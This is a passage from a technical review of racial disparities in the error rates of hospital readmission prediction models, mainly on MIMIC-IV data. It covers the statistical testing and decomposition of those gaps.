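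Jeanselme and colleagues report the size of the gap but not which group did worse. Their formula compares each group with all patients outside it and keeps the largest difference, while a footnote limits the groups of interest to Black and White patients. The gap is probably between those two groups, but it could be between White patients and everyone else.

### Why audits of nearly the same records disagree

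The model is unlikely to explain the difference between the two audits' results. The audits by Adisa and by Najafi and colleagues both used LightGBM with 300 trees and the same learning rate. The only setting that clearly differs is the maximum number of leaves per tree, 63 against 31.

Najafi and colleagues' model used very different features from Adisa's. It had 23,430, including laboratory results, drug ingredients and where patients went after discharge. But Najafi and colleagues treated each stay independently and do not list prior admissions as a feature, so their model seems to have lacked the input that mattered most in Adisa's.

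The two teams also labelled some stays differently and split the data differently. Neither lists which MIMIC-IV race entries it put in each group.

Those differences are documented, but how much each one contributes is conjecture, because nobody has changed them one at a time.

The extra features may help some groups more than others. The larger model's AUROC is higher than that of Adisa's model by about 0.04 for White patients, 0.06 for Black patients and 0.09 for each of the other groups. If so, the gap opened because every group gained but White patients gained least. Age differences between the groups might explain this.

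The benchmark gives some reason to doubt that features alone explain the difference. One of its models used only demographics, visits, diagnoses and drugs, while others also used procedures and laboratory results, yet their racial gaps on the same stays were within 0.014 of one another. This suggests that the choice of stays matters. Jeanselme and colleagues required two years of earlier records for every patient, which excludes newcomers to the hospital. Still, none of the seven models whose gaps they report was as simple as Adisa's, so features remain a possible explanation.

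Adisa's figures also need checking because AUROC, FNR and PPV are all nearly equal across the five groups, which is difficult to achieve if readmission rates differ. If the rates in Adisa's test set varied by race in the same proportions as in Najafi and colleagues' cohort, the formula that links FNR, PPV and FPR would give an FPR of about 37% for Black patients, 34% for White patients and 23% for Other/Unknown. The model would then be catching about the same share of readmissions in the Other/Unknown group with far fewer false alarms, so its AUROC should be clearly higher there, but the reported AUROC is nearly the same as for the other groups.

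So readmission rates in Adisa's test set probably hardly differ by race, which would be odd for a cohort drawn from the same records. Adisa's AUROC is also almost level across age groups, while the other model's falls steeply with age. A mundane but speculative explanation is that joining the tables misaligned the group labels with the predictions, since shuffled labels make every group look like the average. Adisa's code is public, and printing the readmission rate for each racial group would settle the question quickly.

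The broader disagreement would take only slightly longer to resolve. A researcher could train a model on each feature set using the same cohort, label, and patient-level split, then change one element at a time to see when the gap appears.

### Models that read clinical notes

Discharge summaries may mention things that codes leave out, such as whether anyone is at home to help. Using them could narrow a racial gap, or widen it if staff write less about some patients. Published figures do not yet show which. Najafi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.72 for a language model that uses discharge narratives from MIMIC-IV, and 0.68 for another that combines notes with structured data, but they give only overall results for both.

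An audit of a model that reads clinical notes would need its own comparison group. The note-reading study that Najafi and colleagues use as their main benchmark covered 303,571 stays, while their own cohort had 422,622. The benchmark study was smaller partly because it required a discharge summary. If summaries are missing more often for one racial group, a change in the error gap could come from excluding those patients rather than from using the notes.

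Some other MIMIC-IV papers report readmission rates by race but not the model's errors. *Mitigating Clinical Confounding in AI Models* covers 53,639 adults who had been in intensive care, 11.5% of whom were readmitted within 30 days. The racial group with the highest rate depends on which patients a study includes. White patients had the highest rate in this cohort, 11.9%, whereas Black patients had the highest rate in Najafi and colleagues' broader cohort.

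### The older MIMIC-III audit

*Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (Raza, 2023), an earlier audit, trained a small neural network on about 6,500 examples from MIMIC-III, half of them readmissions. The model missed 12% of readmitted White patients and 2% of readmitted Black patients. It also wrongly flagged White patients more often than Black patients (35% vs. 27%).

Under Raza's rule, a group passes if its error rate is between 80% and 125% of the rate for White patients. Black patients' false negative rate was about a sixth of White patients', far below that range, but the discussion doesn't mention it. The discussion also says Black patients had a higher false positive rate than White patients, the reverse of what the table shows.

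A more serious problem is that Raza's figures do not match the even split between readmitted and non-readmitted patients that the paper describes. A group's FPR, FNR and share of patients flagged together determine its readmission rate, and the figures imply rates of about 7% for Black patients and 4% for White patients. It is therefore unclear which patients the audit covered. The outcome is also unclear, because Raza sets out to predict returns to intensive care but takes the label from hospital admissions. The audit is of interest mainly as an early attempt, and its error gaps are not a baseline for MIMIC-IV.

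A better-documented study of MIMIC-III, *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022), found a gap in the opposite direction. It tested a widely used model of death in hospital, which ranked Black patients less accurately than White patients. A result for mortality can't be carried over to readmission, even within the same database.

### Ten million discharges in two states

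The largest racial audit of readmission scores, by Wang and colleagues, used non-MIMIC data on 10.6 million adult discharges from Maryland and Florida between 2016 and 2019. The data track patients across hospitals within each state, so they include readmissions that a single hospital's records miss. The outcome was unplanned readmission within 30 days, as defined by CMS.

They applied LACE with its usual cutoff, and the HOSPITAL score without two laboratory values that the data lacked. They also tested the statistical model behind CMS's hospital-wide readmission measure, first with its published weights and then after retraining it on half the data. They limited both versions of the CMS model to general medical patients, leaving out surgery and several specialties.

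| Model and state | FNR, White | FNR, Black | FNR difference | FPR, White | FPR, Black | FPR difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 0.72 | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | +0.05 |
| LACE, Florida | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 | +0.05 |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 0.71 | 0.59 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| CMS as published, Maryland | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.54 | +0.11 |
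| CMS as published, Florida | 0.47 | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 | +0.13 |
| CMS retrained, Maryland | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 | +0.04 |
| CMS retrained, Florida | 0.41 | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |

The differences are Black minus White. Wang and colleagues calculated them before rounding, so some are 0.01 away from what the columns suggest.

Every model missed a larger share of readmitted White patients and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients. Taken at face value, the scores put White patients at a disadvantage, because the patients a model misses go without follow-up.

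Wang and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. Black patients in their data had more chronic illness and higher readmission rates. The team suggests that White patients may go to hospital more readily when their risk is low, which makes their returns harder to predict. Some of the Black patients counted as false positives may have needed to come back but put it off or couldn't get care. In that case, cutting follow-up for Black patients to reduce false positives would take help from people who need it.

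Much of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a group with higher average risk tends to have a lower FNR and a higher FPR at any fixed threshold, even if the model behaves the same way for every group. In Maryland, for example, LACE flagged 18.6% of Black patients' stays and 12.9% of White patients'. Calculated from the published rates, about a quarter of the flagged patients in each group were readmitted, so PPV was almost equal even though FNR differed by ten points.

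Retraining the CMS model on local data reduced the FNR difference from 0.10 to 0.05 in Maryland and from 0.18 to 0.13 in Florida. This may partly explain why Adisa's model, trained and tested at one hospital, has a smaller gap than scores developed elsewhere.

The gaps also varied widely between hospitals. They generally shrank as the share of Black patients rose. Where more than half the patients were Black, the gaps were close to zero in Maryland hospitals and reversed direction for LACE and HOSPITAL in Florida hospitals. In the Maryland hospitals with the highest shares of Black patients, both groups were readmitted more often than average, so a small gap was not a sign of good care. Because the gaps varied so much, a gap measured at one hospital, including the one in Boston, is not a safe estimate of the gap at another.

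### Which group does worse

| Audit | Outcome | Sample | Measure | Gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adisa | 30-day readmission, MIMIC-IV | 62,285 stays | AUROC, five groups | 0.011 | Black highest, Asian lowest |
| Adisa | Same | Same | FNR, five groups | 0.034 | Other/Unknown highest, Asian lowest |
| Adisa | Same | Same | FNR, Black and White | 0.001 | Black higher |
| Najafi and colleagues | 30-day readmission, MIMIC-IV | 85,040 stays | AUROC, five groups | 0.052 | Other/Unknown highest, White lowest |
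| Najafi and colleagues | Same | Same | AUROC, Black and White | 0.026 | Black higher |
| Jeanselme and colleagues | 30-day readmission, MIMIC-IV | Up to 50,000 stays | AUROC, probably Black and White | 0.052–0.066 | Not reported |
| Raza | 30-day readmission after intensive care, MIMIC-III | About 6,500 examples | FNR, Black and White | 0.10 | White higher |
| Wang and colleagues | 30-day unplanned readmission, Maryland | Up to 1.9 million discharges | FNR, Black and White | 0.05–0.10 | White higher |
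| Wang and colleagues | Same, Florida | Up to 8.7 million discharges | FNR, Black and White | 0.11–0.18 | White higher |
| Wang and colleagues | Same, both states | Up to 10.6 million discharges | FPR, Black and White | 0.02–0.13 | Black higher |

The low AUROC for White patients also appears outside Boston. Shih, Wojtusiak and Durbha (*Disparities in Hospital Readmissions and Lack of Fairness*) trained models on almost two million New York hospital stays from 2016 and found an AUROC of 0.68 for White patients, 0.72 for Hispanic patients and 0.74 for Asian patients. In Florida, all four of Wang and colleagues' models ranked readmission risk slightly more accurately among Black patients than among White patients.

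These audits provide little evidence that readmission models on MIMIC-IV miss Black patients more often than White patients. But the only false negative rates by race for MIMIC-IV are Adisa's, which come from one model at one threshold, and Adisa's subgroup figures need checking more than those of the other audits.

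## Checking whether a gap is larger than chance

Two groups of patients will almost always show slightly different error rates, even if the model works equally well for both. So before explaining a racial gap, an analyst should check whether chance alone could have produced it. Chance could easily account for Adisa's largest racial gap in FNR, but it is very unlikely to explain the AUROC gap that Najafi and colleagues found between White and Hispanic patients.

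### Why readmissions matter more than group size

Only readmitted patients count towards FNR, so the others add nothing to its precision. A group with 4,000 stays and 200 readmissions gives a less precise FNR than a group with 2,000 stays and 400 readmissions.

*PRImary care Management of lower Urinary tract Symptoms in men*, a urology study protocol, describes a plan to test predictions of three conditions in the same 325 men. The researchers expected 185, 101 and 52 of the men to have the respective conditions, and calculated that these numbers would let them estimate sensitivity (the share of true cases caught, or 1 − FNR) to within 8, 10 and 14 percentage points.

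The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to another. For the FNR of a group with *n* readmissions it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{FNR \times (1-FNR)}{n}}$$

and for the difference between groups A and B it is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{FNR_A(1-FNR_A)}{n_A} + \frac{FNR_B(1-FNR_B)}{n_B}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Halving its width takes four times as many readmissions.

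### Two gaps compared

Adisa's largest racial gap is between 4,119 stays by Other/Unknown patients, with an FNR of 0.405, and 1,966 stays by Asian patients, with an FNR of 0.372. Adisa does not report how many of these stays led to readmission. If the rate was 18% in both groups, as in the whole test set, there were about 741 and 354 readmissions, and

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.405 \times 0.595}{741} + \frac{0.372 \times 0.628}{354}} \approx 0.031$$

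The gap of 0.033 is about one standard error. (Adisa gives it as 0.034, presumably from unrounded rates.) Its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.09, so the true gap could be zero or nearly three times the reported one. The 18% assumption makes little difference, since the standard error is 0.032 with the readmission rates that Najafi and colleagues found for these two groups, 15.4% and 18.6%.

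Najafi and colleagues published a 95% interval for each group's AUROC. The intervals for White patients (0.722 to 0.732) and Hispanic patients (0.758 to 0.787) do not overlap. The gap of 0.046 is nearly six times its standard error, as estimated from the widths of the intervals.

Two groups can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals for Black patients (0.743 to 0.763) and Hispanic patients overlap, but the groups differ by about 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass a conventional test. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

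AUROC is also easier to estimate precisely because it uses every patient in the group. The interval for Hispanic patients is about ±0.015 for AUROC and would be about ±0.04 for FNR in Adisa's somewhat smaller test set. An audit can therefore establish a gap in AUROC without determining whether there is one in FNR.

### Resampling patients instead of stays

The formulas above treat every stay as independent, but many patients have more than one stay. Najafi and colleagues' cohort averages 2.4 stays per patient. *FairLens* (2020), which used an early release of MIMIC-IV, found an average of 3.76 among patients with at least two stays. If a model flags a patient because of many recent admissions, it will probably flag the same patient again at the next stay. Eight correct flags for one patient are therefore weaker evidence than eight for different patients, so the true standard error of Adisa's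 gap is probably above 0.031.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples patients. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) sets out the procedure for accuracy, and it works the same way for an FNR gap:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the stays of each patient drawn, once for each time the patient was drawn.
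3. Calculate FNR in both groups at the same threshold as before, and subtract.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the 95% interval.

Resampling individual records breaks the correlation within each patient, as *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) explains for patients with several images. Najafi and colleagues used 2,000 resamples but do not say whether they drew patients or stays. If they drew stays, their intervals are probably too narrow. But the standard error of the White–Hispanic gap would have to triple for the interval to reach zero, which is unlikely with 2.4 stays per patient.

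The bootstrap fails in very small groups. If a group has nine readmissions and the model caught all of them, every resample gives an FNR of zero and the interval has no width, even though nine patients are too few to show that the model never misses anyone. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) switches to a Bayesian calculation when any of the four counts in a comparison is below 30. It also works out when a group is too small for the test to detect any disparity. If 40% of people overall get an unfavorable decision, at least eight people in a group of ten must get one before the test detects a disparity. Adisa's model misses about 39% of readmitted patients, so in a group with ten readmissions it would have to miss roughly eight before the test detected a disparity.

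Resampling the test set also doesn't show how results would vary if the analyst trained the model again. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) separate variation between training runs from variation between test cases, and show that a larger test set reduces only the variation between test cases. A hospital auditing one fixed model can ignore variation between training runs, but a researcher who claims that LightGBM treats groups equally on MIMIC-IV should train it several times with different random seeds.

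### Choosing the largest of many gaps

Adisa's five racial groups form ten pairs, and the reported gap is the largest of the ten, which tends to exaggerate the disparity. If all five groups had the same true FNR, the largest gap would still average about 0.04 with the readmission counts estimated above, which is more than the observed gap.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every common summary of group differences they examined, including the largest rate minus the smallest. The bias was worse with many small groups, and an ordinary bootstrap did not remove it. In their simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the correct value of zero.

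Lum and colleagues' correction subtracts the groups' average squared standard error from the observed variance. For Adisa's five FNRs, the variance is about 0.00015 and the average squared standard error is about 0.00030, so the result is negative, which Lum and colleagues would report as zero. (Bootstrap intervals need roughly twice the subtraction, because resampling adds noise.) The five rates are closer together than chance would usually leave them, but equal true rates would still produce a spread this small about one time in five. Misaligned group labels, which could explain Adisa's other results, would do so equally often, so this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

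Testing many pairs also creates false alarms. Adisa's 16 subgroups form 27 pairs within race, age, gender and insurance. An analyst who tested FNR in all 27 at the usual 5% level should expect one or two significant gaps even if the model were equally accurate for everyone.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, which suits a short list of racial comparisons. With ten pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags, which suits a broad search for groups to investigate further. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) applied each to separate families of comparisons. For audits of very many overlapping groups, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023)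 gives bootstrap bounds that hold for all of them at once.

All four gaps between White patients and the other racial groups in Najafi and colleagues' audit remain statistically significant after Holm's correction for the ten pairwise comparisons. The gap between Black and Hispanic patients is no longer significant.

The best protection against mistaking chance for a real gap is to specify the main comparison before looking at the results. For a readmission model, that would usually be between the false negative rates (FNRs) of Black and White patients at the threshold the hospital plans to use.

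### The smallest gap an audit could detect

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test would probably find. By convention, "probably" means 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate, which works out at 2.8 standard errors. For two groups with *n* readmissions each,

$$\text{minimum detectable gap} = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times FNR \times (1-FNR)}{n}}$$

When the FNR is 0.39, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 1,500 readmissions in each group, or about 8,300 stays per group at an 18% readmission rate. A different threshold would change these numbers only slightly if the FNR stayed between 0.30 and 0.70, because FNR × (1 − FNR) is between 0.21 and 0.25 in that range.

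Because Adisa's test set has roughly 7,400 readmissions of White patients, a second group needs only about 830 for the comparison. The Black group has about 2,030, well above that threshold. The Other/Unknown, Hispanic and Asian groups all have too few.

These numbers are much higher than the usual advice for testing a model. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably more than 250. A comparison of two groups with 250 readmissions each could detect only an FNR gap of about 0.12 or more.

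Najafi and colleagues ran 20-fold cross-validation, which tests on every patient once, but reported results by race only for a fixed fifth of the cohort. Pooling the predictions from all 20 folds would provide about five times as many readmissions and cut the standard errors by more than half.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested how much detectability affects an audit's findings. They ran the audit procedure of that name on synthetic patients, so they knew which disparities were real. They simulated 16 conditions, including 30-day readmission, with 12,000 patients per condition in each of three random cohorts. They compared patients by 15 characteristics, including race, age, income and insurance. The models did not receive these characteristics as inputs, but some clinical inputs were correlated with them.

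For each characteristic, they took the largest difference between any two groups in either FNR or FPR. They then shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, checked how often this produced a gap at least as large, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

Larger gaps were significant more often, but the size of a characteristic's gap correlated only moderately with the number of conditions in which it was significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable size raised the correlation to 0.78. Race, for example, had the fifth largest average gap, 0.27, but it was significant in only 11 of the 16 conditions because the smallest racial group had about nine patients with the outcome. Food security had a smaller gap, 0.19, but each group had at least 123 patients with the outcome, and the gap was significant in all 16 conditions.

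The direction of this result makes sense, but 15 characteristics are too few to measure the improvement well. Rough 95% intervals for the two correlations are 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.9. The detectable sizes are also unreliable as cutoffs. Twelve of the 15 gaps were below their minimum detectable size, yet seven of those twelve were significant in every condition. One likely reason is that the formula counts only patients with the outcome, while the gap can also come from the false positive rate, which is calculated from the larger group of patients without it.

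### "No significant gap" and "no gap"

The average gap between age groups in the KAISEN audit was 0.11 and was not significant in any condition. The minimum detectable gap for age was 0.33, so the audit had little chance of detecting a real gap of 0.11. Roy and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that there is no age disparity.

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small sample rarely provides enough evidence, so a test on few patients will usually show no significant gap even if one exists. In an equivalence test, the analyst chooses the largest acceptable gap in advance, assumes that the true gap is at least that large, and checks for evidence that it is smaller. The test passes at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the acceptable range.

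*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses this approach to audit insurance prices, with three possible verdicts. A model passes if the interval is entirely inside the acceptable range and fails if it is entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

The table shows an equivalence test of Adisa's results, again assuming 18% of stays in each group led to readmission. A positive gap means the model missed a larger share of readmissions in that group than among White patients.

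| Group compared with White patients | Estimated readmissions | FNR gap | Minimum detectable gap | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,034 | 0.001 | 0.034 | −0.019 to 0.021 |
| Hispanic | 637 | 0.009 | 0.057 | −0.024 to 0.042 |
| Asian | 354 | −0.014 | 0.074 | −0.057 to 0.029 |
| Other/Unknown | 741 | 0.019 | 0.053 | −0.012 to 0.050 |

None of the four gaps is statistically significant. If the largest acceptable gap is 0.05, the Black and Hispanic groups pass, the Other/Unknown group narrowly misses passing, and there is too little information to judge the Asian group. Under Adisa's limit of 0.10, all four groups pass.

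These intervals treat stays as independent, and resampling by patient would probably widen them. The Hispanic group would no longer pass at 0.05 if its standard error rose by a quarter, while the Black group would fail only if its standard error more than doubled. If Adisa's subgroup figures are correct, they are evidence that this model's FNR is nearly the same for Black and White patients at this threshold.

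An audit designed to show equivalence needs slightly more data than one designed to find a gap. If the true gap is zero and the acceptable limit is 0.05, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,630 readmissions in each group. Huang and Hooker's formula would give about 1,180, which is too few because it accounts for the chance of the interval crossing one limit but ignores the other. If the true gap is 0.02, the audit will need about twice the 1,630.

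## Testing admission type and age as explanations

A racial error gap can appear even if a model is equally accurate for Black and White patients who have the same type of admission. If the model errs more often after emergency admissions, and these make up a larger share of Black patients' admissions, Black patients' overall error rate will be higher. A difference in age can have the same effect. MIMIC-IV has the fields needed to test both explanations, but none of the MIMIC-IV readmission audits described above compares racial groups within an admission type or age band.

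### How each group arrives

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) counted MIMIC-IV admissions by race in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, a study mainly about adding training data. They merged the nine admission types into three.

| Group | Stays | Emergency | Elective | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,327 | 92.6% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| Hispanic | 832 | 89.1% | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Asian | 583 | 86.1% | 11.8% | 2.1% |
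| White | 18,376 | 83.3% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Other | 3,761 | 78.8% | 12.7% | 8.5% |

White patients' stays were more than twice as likely as Black patients' to be elective. The Other group had an unusually large share of urgent stays, possibly because urgent patients often come from another hospital and staff may not ask them about race again.

Tan and colleagues built this cohort to predict death in hospital, and its 25,879 stays are less than 5% of the database. A readmission cohort would have different shares, especially if its rules for observation stays differ. The direction of the Black–White difference is probably more reliable than its size.

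### Splitting a gap into two parts

Suppose *w* is the share of a group's stays that are of a given admission type, and *e* is the group's error rate for that type. The gap between Black patients (B) and White patients (W) is then

$$E_B - E_W = \sum_k (w_{Bk} - w_{Wk})\, e_{Wk} + \sum_k w_{Bk}\,(e_{Bk} - e_{Wk})$$

where *k* runs over the admission types. The first sum is the mix part, the gap that would remain if the model were equally accurate for both groups within every type. The second is the within-type part, which comes from different error rates among patients who arrived in the same way. Economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps.

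Suppose the model errs on 30% of emergency stays, 25% of urgent stays and 15% of elective stays, regardless of race. Using Tan and colleagues' admission-type shares, the overall error rate is 29.0% for Black patients and 27.7% for White patients. This 1.3-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different mix of admission types. If an audit found a 3-point gap, the other 1.7 points would come from differences in error rates between the groups within admission types.

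The formula also limits how much admission type can explain. The share of emergency admissions differs by 9.3 percentage points between Black and White patients, so the mix part cannot exceed 9.3% of the difference between the highest and lowest error rates across admission types. A 5-point gap from mix alone would require the error rates for two admission types to be about 54 points apart. These three broad types could therefore explain a small gap between the two groups but probably not a large one.

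The split depends slightly on which group supplies the reference error rates, so an analyst should swap the groups and report both results. If the results differ much, the racial gap in error rates varies by admission type, and a single figure can't adequately describe the mix part.

### The weights for a false negative rate

The example above weighted each admission route by its share of all stays, which is correct for an overall error rate. For FNR, the weights must be each route's share of the group's readmitted patients. The weights for FPR are shares of the group's patients who were not readmitted, and those for PPV are shares of its flagged patients.

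The size of the mix part depends on whether admission types are weighted by their share of stays or their share of readmissions. If 20% of emergency and urgent stays lead to readmission but only 10% of elective stays do, then elective stays make up 3.4% of Black patients' readmissions and 7.9% of White patients'. Using these shares as weights, and treating the earlier error rates as FNRs, reduces the mix part from 1.3 points to 0.7.

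The gap due to admission mix could also run in the opposite direction. A model identifies readmitted patients by their risk factors, mainly recent admissions, and patients who came in for planned surgery may have few of them. The FNR could therefore be higher after elective stays. If it were 55% after elective stays and 38% after all others, mix alone would make Black patients' FNR about 0.8 percentage points lower than White patients'. Wang and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in Maryland and Florida, but theirs were much larger.

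A small total gap can also result from two larger differences that offset each other. Adisa's FNRs for Black and White patients differ by only 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If admission-type mix lowered Black patients' FNR by 0.8 points, the model would have to miss their readmissions about 0.9 points more often than White patients' within admission types to produce that gap.

### Why AUROC needs a different formula

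A group's AUROC is not an average of its AUROCs for each admission type, because it also compares patients across types. A readmitted emergency patient forms a pair with every elective patient who was not readmitted. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the formula for two groups of patients, and it works the same way for admission types:

$$AUROC = \sum_j \sum_k r_j\, n_k\, A_{jk}$$

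Here *r* is the share of readmitted patients with a given admission type, *n* is the same share among patients who were not readmitted, and *A* is the probability that a readmitted patient of type *j* has a higher score than a non-readmitted patient of type *k*. When *j* and *k* are the same, *A* is the ordinary AUROC for that type.

Pairs of patients with different admission types can greatly affect the overall AUROC. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) includes an artificial example in which a variable has an AUROC of 0.73 over a whole area but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves. The variable distinguishes the halves but is useless within either. A readmission model could likewise appear to rank patients well mainly because it can tell emergency stays from planned ones. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*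 (2025) points out that the opposite can also happen. A model may rank patients well within every type but have a lower overall AUROC because its scores are inconsistent between types.

This makes admission type an unlikely reason for the low AUROC for White patients. Suppose the model has an AUROC of 0.70 within every admission type, and readmission rates are 20% after emergency or urgent stays and 10% after elective ones. A readmitted emergency or urgent patient outranks a non-readmitted elective patient 80% of the time, while a readmitted elective patient outranks a non-readmitted emergency or urgent patient 58% of the time. The overall AUROC is then 0.707 for White patients and 0.703 for Black patients. It is slightly higher for White patients because more of their pairs compare a readmitted emergency or urgent patient with a non-readmitted elective one.

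Poor ranking among elective patients would have little effect on this, because pairs in which both patients are elective make up only about 1% of White patients' pairs.

### Age and the low AUROC for White patients

Age is a better candidate. Najafi and colleagues found that their model's AUROC fell steadily with age.

| Age | Readmission rate | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 19.2% | 0.792 | 0.783–0.800 |
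| 40–54 | 22.1% | 0.752 | 0.744–0.761 |
| 55–64 | 21.4% | 0.734 | 0.724–0.743 |
| 65–74 | 20.1% | 0.724 | 0.714–0.734 |
| 75–84 | 18.8% | 0.674 | 0.662–0.686 |
| 85 and over | 16.4% | 0.668 | 0.649–0.687 |

If White patients are older than the others, they will have more of the stays that the model ranks badly. The best available figure for the age difference comes from intensive care, where *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) found that White patients in MIMIC-IV were on average 6.3 years older than Black patients.

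By a rough calculation, age could explain about half of the 0.026 AUROC gap between Black and White patients. AUROC fell by 0.124 between the youngest and oldest bands, whose typical ages are perhaps 30 and 88. That is about 0.002 per year, so an age difference of 6.3 years would lower White patients' AUROC by about 0.013. The age difference would have to exceed 20 years to explain the whole 0.046 gap between Hispanic and White patients.

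This is only a guide to whether the idea is worth testing. A group's overall AUROC is not the average of the AUROCs for its age bands or admission types, and the age difference among all hospital patients may not be 6.3 years. The largest fall in AUROC is between the 65–74 and 75–84 bands, so the share of patients over 75 may matter more than the mean age.

Calculating AUROC by race within each age band would test the age explanation directly. If age explains the gap, White and Black patients of similar age should have similar AUROCs. If White patients still have the lowest AUROC in every band, age explains at most part of the gap. The comparison will be most precise below 75, because the smaller racial groups may have few older patients.

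Adisa's results fit the age explanation. AUROC in that audit ranged only from 0.685 to 0.697 across age bands, with the highest value at 85 and over, so age could not have caused much of a racial gap. FNRs ranged only from 0.376 to 0.391 by age, so a difference in age mix could not produce a racial FNR gap of more than about 0.016 in that model. These results are weak support, however, because misaligned group labels would flatten differences by both age and race.

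Najafi and colleagues suggest that the oldest patients are hard to rank because their readmissions depend on things the hospital's codes and test results only partly capture. Deaths soon after discharge, which count as "not readmitted", may also contribute. Including these deaths in the outcome would show how much.

### How much the model relies on these features

Najafi and colleagues also measured which features their model used most. They put age, admission type, admission and discharge location, insurance, race, marital status and length of stay in one block of 93 features. That block accounted for 48.5% of the model's gain, the total reduction in training error from all the trees' splits, and no other block exceeded 14.4%.

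Trained on that block alone, the model reached an AUROC of 0.699. When the team retrained it without the block, AUROC fell by only 0.037, because diagnoses, drugs and tests carry some of the same information. Shuffling the block's values among patients in the finished model had a much larger effect, a fall of 0.112. (The team used a compressed version of the features for these tests, with an AUROC of 0.740.)

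The model therefore depends heavily on how patients arrive and leave. But the 48.5% combines eight kinds of information, so it does not separate the contribution of admission type from that of, say, discharge to a nursing home. A high gain also does not mean a feature causes a racial gap. To test that, an analyst could shuffle admission type alone and see whether AUROC or FNR changes more in one racial group than in another.

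### Comparing similar patients by reweighting

Splitting patients by race, age band and admission type at once soon leaves too few readmissions in each cell. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe a way around this, which they call controlled evaluation. To test whether age and admission type explain White patients' low AUROC:

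1. Estimate, from age and admission type alone, the probability that each patient is White.
2. Weight every patient in the test set by that probability. The weighted population then has the same ages and admission types as the White patients.
3. Calculate the model's AUROC in the weighted population, counting each pair by the product of its two weights.
4. Subtract the result from White patients' actual AUROC.

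If age and admission type explain the gap, the difference should be near zero. White patients account for about two-thirds of stays, so the weighted population will be mostly White and the difference will look smaller than a gap between two separate groups. Weighting only the Black patients to match the White patients' ages and admission types is a more sensitive test.

Pfohl and colleagues also worked out when such a test can succeed. If patients with the same features have the same chance of readmission in every group, and the model does not use race, then matching the groups on all the features removes the gap. Matching is not guaranteed to remove the gap when the model uses race, because the model can then give different scores to patients who differ only in race. Both Adisa's model and that of Najafi and colleagues use race, so it would be cleaner to retrain them without it before running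 the test.

The method also cannot distinguish a gap that any model would have from one caused by a poorly fitted model. Suppose a model ranks patients over 75 badly because it lacks information about frailty. Reweighting by age would make age appear to explain the gap, but adding that information might shrink it.

### Different patients or different outcomes

Matching on age and admission type may leave some of the gap in place. The groups may still differ in other features, such as their diagnoses (a covariate shift). Patients with the same features may also have different chances of readmission depending on their group (an outcome shift). For example, two 70-year-olds from different groups may both go home after an emergency stay for heart failure, but only one can get an appointment with a cardiologist.

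Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, separate the two by changing one part of the data at a time. They applied the method to other kinds of groups, but for a racial gap it could work like this:

$$L_{111} - L_{000} = (L_{100} - L_{000}) + (L_{110} - L_{100}) + (L_{111} - L_{110})$$

*L* is the model's error rate. The three digits stand for the distribution of age and sex, the distribution of admission types and diagnoses at a given age and sex, and the chance of readmission given all of these. A 0 means that part comes from White patients, and a 1 means it comes from Black patients. The first two differences are covariate shifts, and the last is the outcome shift. The analyst estimates the error rates that mix 0s and 1s by reweighting, since no real group of patients has one group's ages and the other's diagnoses.

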